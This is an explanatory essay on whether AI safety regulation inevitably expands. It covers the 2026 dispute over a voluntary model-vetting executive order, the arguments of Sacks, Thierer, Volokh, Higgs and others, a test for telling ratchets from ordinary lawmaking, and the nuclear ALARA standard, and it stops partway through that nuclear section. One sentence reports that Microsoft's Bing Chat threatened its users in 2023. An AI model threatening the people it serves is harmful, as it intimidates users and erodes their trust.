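# Does AI safety regulation keep expanding? The precautionary ratchet and mission creep

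## What is the claim that precaution always expands?

The precautionary ratchet is the claim that once a government restricts a technology before anyone has proved it harmful, the restrictions get stricter, spread to subjects their drafters never had in mind, and nobody rolls them back. Since about 2023, opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation have used this claim against plans to test, license or monitor the most capable AI models, often citing nuclear power and drug approval as examples. Supporters of those plans reply that a modest rule can stay modest, and that waiting for proof of harm is also risky.

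In May 2026 the two sides fought over an executive order that President Donald Trump was about to sign. Under the draft, AI developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that officials could find security flaws early. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, quote a clause from the leaked draft that ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House called off the signing roughly three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, telephoned the president. Kahn (2026), citing Politico in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work as licensing in practice and that a later administration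 could easily make it compulsory. The no-licensing clause did not reassure him, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*. Trump signed a version on 2 June. By then, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports, Sacks had secured a 30-day window and an agreement that the order would apply only to advanced models.

Sacks is an accelerationist, meaning he wants AI developed as fast as possible. The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein think his side hurt itself by refusing mild rules. They argue that a little official testing could speed up adoption, since large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to deploy new models if they cannot tell what the risks are. They also argue that refusing mild rules leads to harsher ones, because when an AI-enabled cyberattack comes, a White House with no procedure in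 place will improvise one under pressure, which they call "a recipe for overreach".

In a post in August, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, blamed the public's dislike of AI on "a crisis of trust" and said that his company favours rules with exemptions for smaller firms. Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and that models would have to queue for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, sides with Amodei and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules. That is a fair answer to the charge that regulation kills competition, but it barely addresses the ratchet, since the rules for restaurants could have grown every year without closing the restaurants. Amodei's post also gives little support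 to the idea that rules build trust, because the cure he proposed was for AI companies to deliver the benefits they had promised.

### Weak and strong precaution

Under every version of the precautionary principle, a serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proved it. In the weak form, missing proof is no excuse for doing nothing. In the strong form, the developer must show that a product is safe before selling it. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) explains that drug approval in the United States follows the strong form. The European Union has had the principle in its treaties since 1992.

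Critics tend to describe only the strong form. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that nearly every variety of the precautionary principle treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". Yet the sentence he quotes as the classic formulation, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, is milder. It recommends precautionary measures "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically", though the Wingspread statement goes on to place the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The 2026 order required no developer to prove anything, so it was weak precaution at most. Its critics predicted that it would turn into the strong kind.

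Tokson (2024) makes a more formal case for precaution in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. When nobody can put reliable odds on a catastrophe, he argues, policymakers may use a "maximin" strategy, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose society loses 10 units under a rule whatever happens, and the rule fully prevents a particular disaster. Without the rule, society loses nothing if the technology turns out harmless and 1,000 units if it does not. The worst case is a loss of 10 with the rule and 1,000 without it, so policymakers using maximin would choose the rule whether the chance of disaster is one in five or one in five hundred. Someone comparing expected losses would drop the rule once the chance fell below one in a hundred.

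Tokson limits the method to nontrivial risks of catastrophe, and he grants that regulation could be wrong where the benefits it blocks outweigh the harms. Still, under strict maximin, reassuring evidence has no effect on the rule until it lowers the estimated risk to a trivial level, which helps explain why critics worry.

### Stricter, wider, permanent

"Precaution always expands" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

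One claim is about stringency, which is how much a rule requires of the people it covers. Another is about scope, the range of subjects, firms and systems the rule covers. Scope can grow without any change of purpose, as when a legislature lowers a size threshold to cover more companies. Mission creep is the narrower case in which a law or agency spreads from its original purpose to other subjects. The remaining claim is that precautionary rules are permanent, because governments cannot, or at least do not, withdraw them.

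The statements of 2026 mix these. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that Sacks warned of a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI". FINRA is the industry-run body that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks warned that voluntary standards would become law (stringency) and that regulators would then apply them to open models (scope), which anyone can download and no developer can recall. He said those models might have to be "shut off". The Washington Post's editorial board argued against the May draft on scope alone. Nonzero's *This Week's TACO* quotes the board's view that a review limited to cybersecurity "could easily have broadened" to vaguer safety concerns favoured by advocacy groups.

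Aaron Poynton, an AI executive, argued that oversight can become stricter without any change in the law. In the Washington Examiner's *America does not need a shadow approval system for AI* (2026), he wrote that lawyers, investors and procurement officers begin to treat a voluntary review as the responsible course, until "the optional path becomes the expected one". RealClearMarkets' *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (2026) says more bluntly that voluntary provisions often mean "Comply, or else".

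Some supporters of oversight expect the same thing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order signed in June "scaffolding" for a mandatory system and criticises Trump for stopping short of building it. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. So the sides agree to a surprising degree that voluntary rules can become mandatory. They disagree about whether that change would be unjustified, as the word "ratchet" implies.

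Permanence can also conflict with the other two claims. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated and 17 percent had been updated only once. He offers this as proof that old rules are "almost never revisited", and it may be. But a rule that has never been updated has never been tightened either. If the figures support a ratchet at all, it is one in which the number of rules grows because legislators add new ones, while most existing rules stay the same.

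The ratchet claim also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that every precautionary rule grows without good reason and governments never remove one, so a single clear exception refutes it. The weak form is that such rules grow beyond the evidence more often than chance or ordinary politics would suggest, and that governments relax them less readily than they tighten them. Refuting the weak form requires counting cases. Advocates often state the strong form but defend the weak one when challenged.

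### Who makes the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated the strong form of the claim in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), though he was writing about speech: "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability." His evidence is a decade of fights over social media, in which, he says, any framework for removing even the worst content led officials and pressure groups to demand more removals. Fortune (2023) observed that he gave no specific example of such censorship in AI. Against rules aimed at catastrophe, he argues instead that the fear of AI killing everyone is not a testable hypothesis, and that big companies capture the rules that sincere reformers win. The nearest he comes to mission creep in AI safety is a remark about activists, that worry about hate speech and misinformation branched off from the movement worried about extinction and partly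 took it over. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, doubts even this, because he thinks the people who fear an AI catastrophe are mostly not the people who want speech codes.

Thierer makes the fuller case. He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that the law should allow new technologies by default and deal with harms as they appear. He describes precaution as "layer upon layer of mandates" that build up and block progress. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (Thierer, 2025), he proposed a pause on premature AI regulation to a House committee, which makes sense if rules are hard to remove once they exist.

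Bronwyn Howell, who studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), is often grouped with these writers, but her argument is different. In *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), she says that uncertainty puts pressure on politicians to be seen "doing something", and that the resulting rules guard against the dangers of the previous technology. Her example is the law that required a man with a flag to walk ahead of each early motor car, a precaution suited to bolting horses. The law illustrates a bad rule, but it is a poor example of a ratchet because the requirement was later dropped. Howell also complains that pedestrians who had relied on the man with the flag were then unprepared for faster cars.

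These writers also disagree about whether any precaution is acceptable. Andreessen seems to think none is. His October 2023 manifesto, quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), lists "Precautionary Principle" among the names for a "mass demoralization campaign". Sacks takes a similar view. In June 2026, in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, he called AI "the new climate change", an imminent catastrophe that supposedly requires government intervention. But Thierer accepts the strictest controls where harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic" or directly threatens life, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. Howell wants rules for particular applications instead of one general law.

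People who would accept a narrow testing rule if it stayed narrow may support or oppose it depending on whether they believe the ratchet claim. Those who reject precaution altogether would oppose the rule even with a guarantee that it would never change, so the claim only gives them an extra argument.

*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025) addresses this second group. Salib notes that writers who favour targeted rules against AI disasters kept opposing the actual bills, including New York's RAISE Act. That bill covered only developers spending at least $100 million on training, and concerned disasters that kill over 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He says the writers' objections "tip easily into fully general objections" that would apply to any law. The ratchet argument is open to the same complaint. If every first step leads to the last one, the argument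 counts equally against good and bad first steps, so it cannot help anyone choose between them.

### The reply: waiting for proof is biased too

Many who fear the ratchet propose regulating only on good evidence as a safeguard. In the main reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is valuable but argue that the evidence available at any moment leans toward showing no harm, so requiring strong evidence before acting systematically neglects certain risks.

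The available evidence is biased for several reasons. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Harms spread across society are harder to measure than a model's score on a benchmark. Industry funds or employs many of the researchers. And a disaster without precedent leaves no record until it happens; the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues also print three unattributed passages side by side, from a 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against a California AI bill, and invite the reader to guess which is which. The resemblance is striking, but it proves less than the rest of their case, because a demand for more evidence may be sound advice even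 if similar demands in the past were delaying tactics.

Their remedy depends on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. Documentation and disclosure rules are process rules, and they produce the evidence that everyone says they want, so ignorance becomes a reason to pass them early. Sacks and Poynton, however, regard early, light, information-gathering rules as the first turn of the ratchet. Principle alone cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on what has happened to such rules after governments adopted them.

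### A test for ratchets

The same three questions can be put to a reactor standard, a drug law or an AI bill:

1. Growth: did scope or stringency increase between two dated versions of the rule or mandate?
2. Evidence: did it increase without new evidence to match?
3. Reversal: did the increase then stay in place, with nobody repealing, narrowing or suspending it?

Regulation is a ratchet only if it grows, the growth does not follow new evidence, and no later government undoes it. Growth that follows new evidence is ordinary lawmaking. Growth that happens without new evidence but is later undone is an overshoot, which may be harmful but is a different problem with different remedies.

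Deciding what counts as evidence needs the most care. Casper and colleagues are right that almost any early rule will look unjustified if only deaths and proven damage count, but no rule ever will if restating a fear is enough. A sensible standard would accept incidents, test results and measured jumps in what models can do, provided they came before the change and are relevant to the provision that grew. For example, a hacking incident can justify stricter security testing, but not a copyright clause in the same bill.

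Findings against the claim would include rules that stayed the same size for years, expansions that closely followed new evidence, and repeals or delays that no crisis forced. The strong form of the claim already looks doubtful. Salib notes that rescinding President Biden's executive order on AI was among Trump's first acts on returning to office. Even Chisholm (2026), a critic of new AI laws, mentions in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have* that the EU is delaying parts of its AI Act. The cut in the 2026 review window from 90 days to 30 is weaker evidence against it, because Sacks was predicting what happens after a signature.

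The weak form is much harder to disprove, for two reasons. Nuclear power and drug approval are famous because their rules grew, so a list of famous cases will overstate how common growth is. AI law is also very young. A statute's survival for one year is almost no evidence that it is permanent, and for many AI rules it is still too early to tell whether they will be reversed.

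## By what mechanisms could a safety rule keep growing?

AI laws are still new, so people who fear a ratchet have to rely largely on theories of why rules grow. Most of these theories come from economists and lawyers who were studying something else, such as wartime controls or gun registration. Some explain why a rule might be too strict but not why it would get stricter. Others apply only when the people burdened by a rule are too scattered to complain.

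### Lopsided blame

A regulator can expect hearings and headlines after approving a product that kills people, but usually faces no criticism for rejecting one that would have saved lives, because the people it would have saved never find out. In *Centralized Oversight of the Regulatory State*, the legal scholars Bagley and Revesz (2006) fairly set out the theory that this makes agencies overprotective, but reject it. According to the theory, legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, so they wait for constituents to complain about particular decisions, and agencies become overprotective to avoid these complaints, which the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called "fire alarms". The usual example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which critics accuse of holding back good drugs for fear of approving a bad one.

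Suppose a new product would bring 50 units of benefit but might cause a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Society gains from approval as long as the chance of disaster is below 5 percent. Suppose also that the regulator would suffer 100 units of blame for a disaster it had allowed, but only half a unit for a refusal. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected blame for approving is 1 unit, twice the blame for refusing. The regulator therefore refuses, even though the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm by 40 units. It will approve nothing with a risk above 0.5 percent, a limit ten times stricter than the one that would serve society best.

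However, a regulator with these incentives would be as strict in the twentieth year as in the first. To explain a ratchet, the theory needs a further assumption, such as that each disaster makes the public less forgiving. If the blame for an allowed disaster doubled to 200 units, the regulator's limit would fall to 0.25 percent. This would be a ratchet only if the limit stayed there after memories of the disaster had faded.

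Bagley and Revesz dispute the blame figures. An industry hears early about a rule that will hurt it, knows roughly what the rule will cost and has the money to complain to Congress. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical will almost never trace the illness to an agency that failed to act. If a refusal brought 10 units of blame instead of half a unit, the same regulator would approve products with up to a 10 percent chance of disaster, double what society should accept. Bagley and Revesz conclude that the fire-alarm story "normally cuts in the direction of under-regulation". That seems right for slow harms with no obvious culprit, but less convincing for sudden ones, such as a reactor accident or an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, where people would immediately ask who had let it happen.

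### Rules added after each failure

The phrase "regulatory ratchet" usually means that lawmakers add a rule to the existing ones after each failure, while no comparable event prompts them to remove one. Bardach and Kagan (1982) used it as a chapter title in *Going by the Book*, a study of what they call regulatory unreasonableness. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, approvingly quotes the economists Michael Mandel and Diana Carew, who observe that the political system "understandably, reacts to major events" such as accounting scandals and tainted food.

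Lee (2019) argues in *The Regulatory Ratchet* that failed rules persist because of who gains and who loses from them. Regulators gain little from a good rule and lose little from a bad one, so it hardly matters to them whether the rule works. The people who lose from a rule are a large, scattered group, each losing too little to justify organising, and many never connect the loss with the rule. The people who benefit do organise, as do the lawyers who help them claim and the companies that supply them. When the rule has bad effects, people treat them as a new problem to solve, and another rule attracts more support than repeal. Even sceptics may back the new rule as second best.

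Lee's main example is American health insurance. During the Second World War the government capped wages, so employers competed for workers by offering health insurance, which was exempt from income tax. Lee calculates that an employee who earns $50,000 and pays tax at 20 percent has $37,000 left if she buys a $3,000 policy herself, but $37,600 if her employer buys it and cuts her pay by the same amount. People therefore got insurance through work and lost it when they stopped working, which gave campaigners for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, one of their arguments. The exemption remained after the wage caps ended, and Congress wrote it into the 1954 tax code.

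Lee says that regulation "almost always begets more regulation", but a history of one industry cannot establish that, and a tax exemption is an unusual example of a precautionary rule. His explanation also depends heavily on costs being widely spread. The few developers that New York's RAISE Act bill covered are rich and know exactly what such a law costs them. By Lee's reasoning, they should find it easy to organise for repeal, while the public, which gains from a lower risk of disaster, should find it harder to organise because it is scattered. His theory would fit better if such a law were extended to thousands of small firms, or once enough auditors and consultants depended on it for their income.

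### Crises

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs tried to explain why the American government grew so much in the twentieth century. He argues that in an emergency the public wants action and has little information, so officials can do more of what they like. They tend to prefer controls to taxes because controls hide the cost. A government that drafts soldiers, for example, doesn't have to raise the taxes that would pay for enough volunteers. When the emergency ends, the government gives up much of its new power but keeps some. Agencies and court rulings survive, and citizens who have lived under controls find them less alarming. In his summary for Econlib, an online economics library, Higgs gives the example of New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War and outlasted it.

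He counts growth after a crisis as a ratchet only if government stays larger than it would have been had its earlier growth continued. An AI agency with more staff two years after an incident than before it would not be evidence of a ratchet if its staff had been growing at the same rate all along.

The figures in Higgs's summary give the theory mixed support. British government spending rose from 12.7 percent of national output in 1913 to 26.2 percent in 1920, and stayed above its 1913 level in every later year he lists. But Japan's fell from 25.4 percent in 1937 to 17.5 percent in 1960, despite a world war in between. The economist Tyler Cowen had offered Sweden as a country that acquired a large government while staying out of both wars, and a commenter at Econlib (2014) replied that Sweden had felt the crises without fighting. That may be true, but Swedish spending almost doubled between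 1960 and 1980, from 31 to 60 percent of output, long after the wars ended. Higgs accepts that government also grows for other reasons. He also warns that spending is a poor guide to how many matters a government tries to control, and regulation may follow a different path.

Frazier and Rozenshtein make a prediction of this kind when they warn about rules improvised after an AI-enabled cyberattack, but they cover only the expansion in Higgs's pattern. For the result to be a ratchet, some of those rules would also have to stay in place after the alarm had passed.

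### Slippery slopes

A rule can also make a stronger one more likely when nothing has gone wrong. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt decision B, which you oppose. A sensible line between A and B doesn't rule this out, because other people will decide where to draw it.

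His clearest mechanism works by lowering costs. Suppose a city is considering cameras on its street lamps. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and three-fifths want cameras with both. In each of the two groups that want cameras, 30 percent think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system therefore fails with 42 percent of the vote, but plain cameras pass with 56 percent. Once the city has bought the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The 14 percent who voted for plain cameras and wanted nothing more have helped bring about the outcome they liked least. They cannot undo it, because voters who objected only to the expense have no reason to scrap cameras the city already owns.

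A reporting duty for AI developers could work in the same way. To license models, officials would need to know who is training them and have staff who can test them. A law that makes developers register and share test results would supply that information and a reason to hire the staff, so licensing would cost less to introduce later. This is probably the best argument for Sacks's fear that a later administration could make voluntary vetting compulsory, and it doesn't require anyone to have planned the change. But the mechanism works only if many people already want licensing and are holding back because of the cost. Volokh gives a contrasting case in which 30 percent of voters want no cameras, 40 percent want plain ones and 30 percent want the full system, and the voters at each extreme prefer plain cameras to the other extreme. The moderates can then vote for plain cameras and later join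 the opponents to block anything further.

A rule could also grow because people ignore it. In Volokh's example, a fifth of voters would rather have no ban on marijuana, but if there is one, they would rather see the police enforce it than see people ignore it. A harsh ban proposed from scratch gets 50 percent of the vote, short of the 55 percent he assumes a change needs. A lenient ban gets 60 percent, and so does a later proposal to toughen it. This suggests that a voluntary AI code might lead to a compulsory one because developers ignored it.

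A law can also change attitudes, because people often take its existence as a sign that the reasoning behind it is sound. They may remember that reasoning more broadly than legislators intended. Red-light cameras might persuade some voters that it is acceptable for the police to photograph offenders, and others that it is acceptable for the police to film anyone in public. Existing laws can influence judges in a similar way. Vermont's supreme court relied partly on adoption and discrimination laws the legislature had already passed when it required the state to give same-sex couples the benefits of marriage. Volokh expects such effects to be stronger where the subject is complicated and the public trusts the institution making the rule. AI is complicated, but it is unclear whether voters trust the people regulating it.

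Volokh is more cautious than many who use the metaphor. He lists six routes by which gun registration might lead to confiscation, including a change of attitudes and a loss of political power as fewer people buy guns. He finds only two fairly plausible, and both depend on registration making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. He also notes that one decision can make a later one less likely. In one of his slopes, officials run a small scheme, correct their early mistakes and so persuade voters to trust them with a larger one. This is hard to call a ratchet because the growth follows evidence, although the evidence is about the officials' competence and not the size of the danger.

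### Bargaining for votes

Bills also grow before they become law, for reasons that may have little to do with caution. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators support a bill confined to catastrophic AI risks. Eight others care little about catastrophe but want to protect artists' copyright. Adding a copyright clause would bring the total to 53, enough to pass the bill if no more than two of the original supporters withdraw. Adding provisions on other subjects to win votes is called accretion, and the sponsors may dislike every word they add. They will probably stop once they have a safe majority, because each further clause could lose them votes.

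The same bargaining can make a bill smaller. The sponsors might win eight votes by exempting small firms or dropping a licence requirement. Bargaining is therefore a reason to expect bills to cover more subjects, but not to expect stricter rules. Packages can also make cuts. Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Review Commission + Regulatory Budget = A Diet for Better, More Effective Regulations* reports that the United States closed no major military base between 1977 and 1988, because each base had a member of Congress to defend it. Congress then let an independent commission draw up a list that would take effect unless Congress rejected all of it. The first round closed or realigned 11 major bases and 80 smaller installations.

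### Standards with no stopping point

Some rules can tighten without a new vote by legislators. A duty to make something as safe as is reasonable requires more whenever safety gets cheaper or instruments detect smaller amounts of a poison, whereas a speed limit of 50 stays the same. A famous example is the nuclear industry's duty to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). American environmental law has many similar standards, such as the Clean Water Act's "ample margin of safety". By contrast, a compute threshold, which applies an AI law to models trained with more than a set number of calculations, is a figure written into the law, though more developers may cross it as computing gets cheaper.

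In England, local authorities near certain protected waterways may approve new housing only if they are certain "beyond any reasonable scientific doubt" that it will not harm nutrient levels in the water. Vitali and Marsh say in *The Rise of the Regulators*, a 2024 report for the British think tank Policy Exchange, that this test has held up about 150,000 homes with planning permission. Some doubt always remains, so a standard that requires its absence has no natural limit.

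Vitali and Marsh write of a "risk aversion ratchet". In the foreword to their report, Mark Sedwill, a former head of the British civil service, says that ministers add a safety margin to what Parliament enacted, regulators add one to the ministers' version, and compliance teams inside companies add another. If Parliament set a limit of 100 and each of these groups cut it by a fifth, the working limit would fall to 80, then 64, then about 51, a figure no official would have chosen. The process ends when there are no more layers, so it can explain a large overshoot but not continuing growth, unless regulators later write the industry's cautious practice into the rule and each group adds its margin again.

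An open-ended duty also needs someone willing to enforce it. Bagley and Revesz note that nearly all the statutes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers call for a margin of safety. Yet the agency added only seven substances to its list of hazardous air pollutants in the first two decades of the Clean Air Act.

### Are regulators really zealots?

Bagley and Revesz cite the seven pollutants as evidence against the economist William Niskanen's theory that officials try to enlarge their budgets. If the EPA had been trying to do that, it would have listed as many substances as it could, because each would have needed studies and inspectors. They also describe the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety. In the mid-1970s it gave up much of its ambitious rulemaking and turned to recalling vehicles. Its staff grew to more than 900, the largest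 in its history, and its inflation-adjusted budget peaked, while the costs it imposed on manufacturers fell steeply. An agency can grow while its rules weaken, so an AI institute's headcount would be poor evidence that oversight had become stricter.

Bagley and Revesz also reply to the claim that safety agencies attract true believers. They concede that many EPA employees care about the environment, but argue that officials also want careers and workable rules, and that presidents appoint the people at the top. Staff at the Energy Department or the Forest Service may lean the other way. Another theory, which Andreessen applies to AI, is that big companies seek regulation to shut out rivals. Bagley and Revesz point out that a rule can do this and still be too weak. For example, existing factories would welcome a law that imposed costly pollution controls only on new factories, even if total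 pollution stayed far too high.

Industry takes part in rulemaking far more than its opponents do. Industry groups submitted 67 percent of the comments on 28 hazardous waste rules that the EPA issued between 1988 and 1990, while environmental groups submitted 2 percent. Over the same period, companies and trade associations brought 91 percent of the challenges to EPA rules in the main federal appeals court for such disputes. These figures measure participation, not outcomes. Bagley and Revesz do not claim that agencies regulate too little more often than too much, only that theories predicting overregulation are no more plausible than those predicting underregulation.

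Their critique is strong against the idea that a zealous agency drives the growth, but most of the other mechanisms do not depend on one. The EPA, for example, had been reluctant to regulate hazardous pollutants, but the rules grew anyway when Congress, tired of waiting, wrote 189 pollutants into the law itself in 1990.

Other forces limit or reverse the growth of rules. Congress cut the car-safety agency's budgets for research and rulemaking while paying for its recalls, and the threat of court challenges helped turn the agency away from writing standards. Ronald Reagan staffed agencies with officials who shared his wish to deregulate, and he had a White House office review new rules. Bagley and Revesz describe the office's work as a "one-way ratchet" toward weaker regulation, because it checks whether rules cost too much but seldom whether they are too lax. Presidents can also cancel executive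 orders, as Trump did with Biden's order on AI.

Some of these brakes also slow repeal. Agencies must generally consult the public and survive lawsuits before they tighten or loosen a rule. Cato Institute's *Embracing Ossification* describes how the debate over these procedures shifted in 2017, when the Trump administration set out to deregulate. Opponents of regulation had long championed the procedures, which now hindered their own side. Slow procedures can therefore make rules last without making them grow, and someone who looked only at how rarely governments repeal rules could mistake this persistence for a ratchet.

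### Telling the mechanisms apart

The theories differ in when they predict growth and what they predict will grow, so a dated history of a rule can support some of them and count against others.

| Mechanism | When growth should come | What should grow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided blame | After visible harms with an obvious culprit | Strictness of an agency's decisions | The agency relaxes when firms complain about delay |
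| Rules added after failures | In separate steps, one after each failure | The number of rules, with old ones left in place | Lawmakers remove old rules as they add new ones, or those who pay win repeal |
| Crisis | In a sudden jump, with a partial retreat later | Government powers, to a level above the earlier trend | Powers fall back to the trend, or grow as fast in calm years |
| Slippery slope | Once the first rule is working, perhaps with no incident | A stronger rule that uses the first one's data, staff or reasoning | Places that never had the first rule adopt the stronger one just as readily |
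| Bargaining | Before the final votes | The range of subjects in a bill | The added clauses win no supporters |
| Open-ended standard | Gradually, while the legal text stays the same | Strictness in practice | Demands stay level as controls get cheaper |

A single event will often fit several rows. Suppose a state tightens its testing rules a month after criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital. Blame, accumulation and crisis would all predict that, but the legislature may also simply have learned from the attack. The content of the change helps to separate these explanations. A test for the weakness the criminals exploited looks like learning, whereas a general power to suspend models looks more like Higgs's crisis, especially if the state later gives up some of that power but keeps the rest. Lopsided blame is mainly a theory about agencies, so it would fit better if the regulator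 had become stricter in its own decisions before the legislature met.

Slippery slopes are the hardest to establish, because voters may simply have wanted both a reporting law and the licensing law that followed it. The best evidence would be a comparison with similar states that never passed the reporting law, or records showing that officials relied on the reports to set up the licences. Bargaining is easier to detect, since legislatures publish successive drafts. A copyright clause added between the committee's version and the final vote cannot result from experience under the law, because the law does not yet exist.

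## Did ALARA make nuclear power expensive?

Many critics of precaution blame the cost of nuclear power on ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even where they are already within the legal limits. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed abolishing this duty and accepted much of the critics' account of how it had grown. But the NRC also estimated that abolition would save the industry less than $10 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ALARA made nuclear power too expensive to compete.

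### The linear model and the dose limits

Studies of atomic-bomb survivors show that high doses of radiation cause cancer. The effects of low doses are harder to measure. About 20 percent of Americans die of cancer anyway, so a few extra deaths among people who received small doses can't be distinguished from chance variation and the effects of smoking and diet. Regulators therefore estimate the risk with the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which starts from the risk observed at high doses and assumes that it falls in proportion to the dose, so that even a very small dose carries some risk.

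The rem is the American unit of radiation dose, and people receive roughly 0.3 rem a year from natural sources. The NRC's 2026 proposal uses a fatal cancer risk of 5 in 10,000 per rem. If 100 people receive 10 rem each, their collective dose is 1,000 person-rem, the same as for 10,000 people who receive 0.1 rem each, so LNT predicts half a cancer death in either group. Nobody could detect half a death among 10,000 people, about 2,000 of whom will die of cancer anyway. Scientists often assume a gentler slope at low doses, partly because cells can repair some damage, but under that assumption every dose still carries some risk.

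US rules limit a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. The NRC estimates that receiving the public limit every year for 70 years would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. It considers the risk at these limits acceptable, though not zero. When it last rewrote the standards, in 1991, it set the worker limit so that the risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer roughly matched the risk of death in jobs without radiation.

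ALARA covers the risk that remains at doses below the limits. Operators must make "every reasonable effort" to reduce doses further, taking into account the available technology, the cost of an improvement compared with its benefit, and the public interest in using nuclear energy. Suppose a repair would give a welder 2 rem, which is within the limit. If hanging a lead blanket would halve the dose in ten minutes, the operator has to hang it. If halving the dose would require new pipework throughout the building, the operator can refuse. The regulation does not define where reasonable effort ends between these two cases.

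### From "practicable" to "reasonably achievable"

In 1959 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, recommended keeping radiation doses "as low as practicable". In 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed requiring American nuclear plants to meet that standard for their radioactive emissions. The engineer Jack Devanney writes in *ALARA* that the industry objected even though it was desperate to get plants running. The policy took effect in 1975 with "reasonably achievable" in place of "practicable".

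One part of the 1975 policy required the designer of a plant's waste-treatment system to keep adding proven equipment as long as each item cost no more than $1,000 for each person-rem it avoided among people living within 50 miles. The designer had to start with whatever gave the most benefit for its cost. The general duty to protect workers had no binding figure, though the NRC suggested $1,000 in guidance for some licensees.

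### Devanney's argument

Devanney, who has worked on reactor designs for the company ThorCon, thinks that "reasonably" came to mean "affordably". He argues that an official whose only job is to prevent releases of radiation gains nothing from cheap electricity, and so will keep adding requirements. But the official also needs some nuclear plants to regulate, so his best policy is to raise the cost of nuclear power until it can barely compete with other sources. ALARA gives him the legal authority to do this, because a requirement is evidently achievable if a plant can meet it and still sell its power.

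Suppose coal power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a nuclear plant could produce power for 4. The regulator can add 2 cents' worth of requirements. If an inventor then finds a way to produce nuclear power for 3 cents, the regulator can add 3 cents' worth. Customers still pay 6 cents and the inventor earns nothing, so the next inventor doesn't bother. Devanney, in *There are only tradeoffs, part 2*, concludes that better technology cannot rescue nuclear power, because it only gives the regulator more room to raise costs.

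The ratchet comes from changes in the price of rival fuels. Fossil fuel prices soared in the 1970s, and Devanney argues that requirements for nuclear plants rose with them. Coal became cheaper after 1980, but the requirements remained, and new construction stopped. Officials then tightened requirements for the plants already running. Devanney thinks a plant with its construction debts paid off should produce power for less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, but by the 1990s the cost was above 4 cents, still low enough to compete with coal. Fracking then brought the fuel cost of gas power down to about 3 cents, and some nuclear plants closed early.

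He supports this with two stories. Three reactors in Spain that normally employ 850 people ran with 120 during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he takes as proof that most of the staff are unnecessary. At a government laboratory in Idaho, a forklift carrying a badly drained fuel cask dripped pool water along a road. Workers dug up and buried a strip of asphalt two feet wide and half a mile long. The contractor then repaved the road with local slag, which was more radioactive than the buried asphalt.

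The road was a waste of money, but it was not part of a power station. The Spanish figure shows how many people can keep reactors running for a while, not how many it takes to refuel and maintain them for years. Devanney does not cite a decision in either essay in which a regulator looked at the price of coal before choosing a requirement. The pattern in prices is also weak evidence, because it has a simpler explanation. Utilities do not order plants that they expect to lose money, and they close plants that do, so the remaining plants will often look barely competitive, whatever regulators are trying to achieve.

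If "reasonable" means "affordable", as his theory holds, the amount operators must spend to avoid a given dose should depend on their profits. The NRC's official method uses a figure other than profits.

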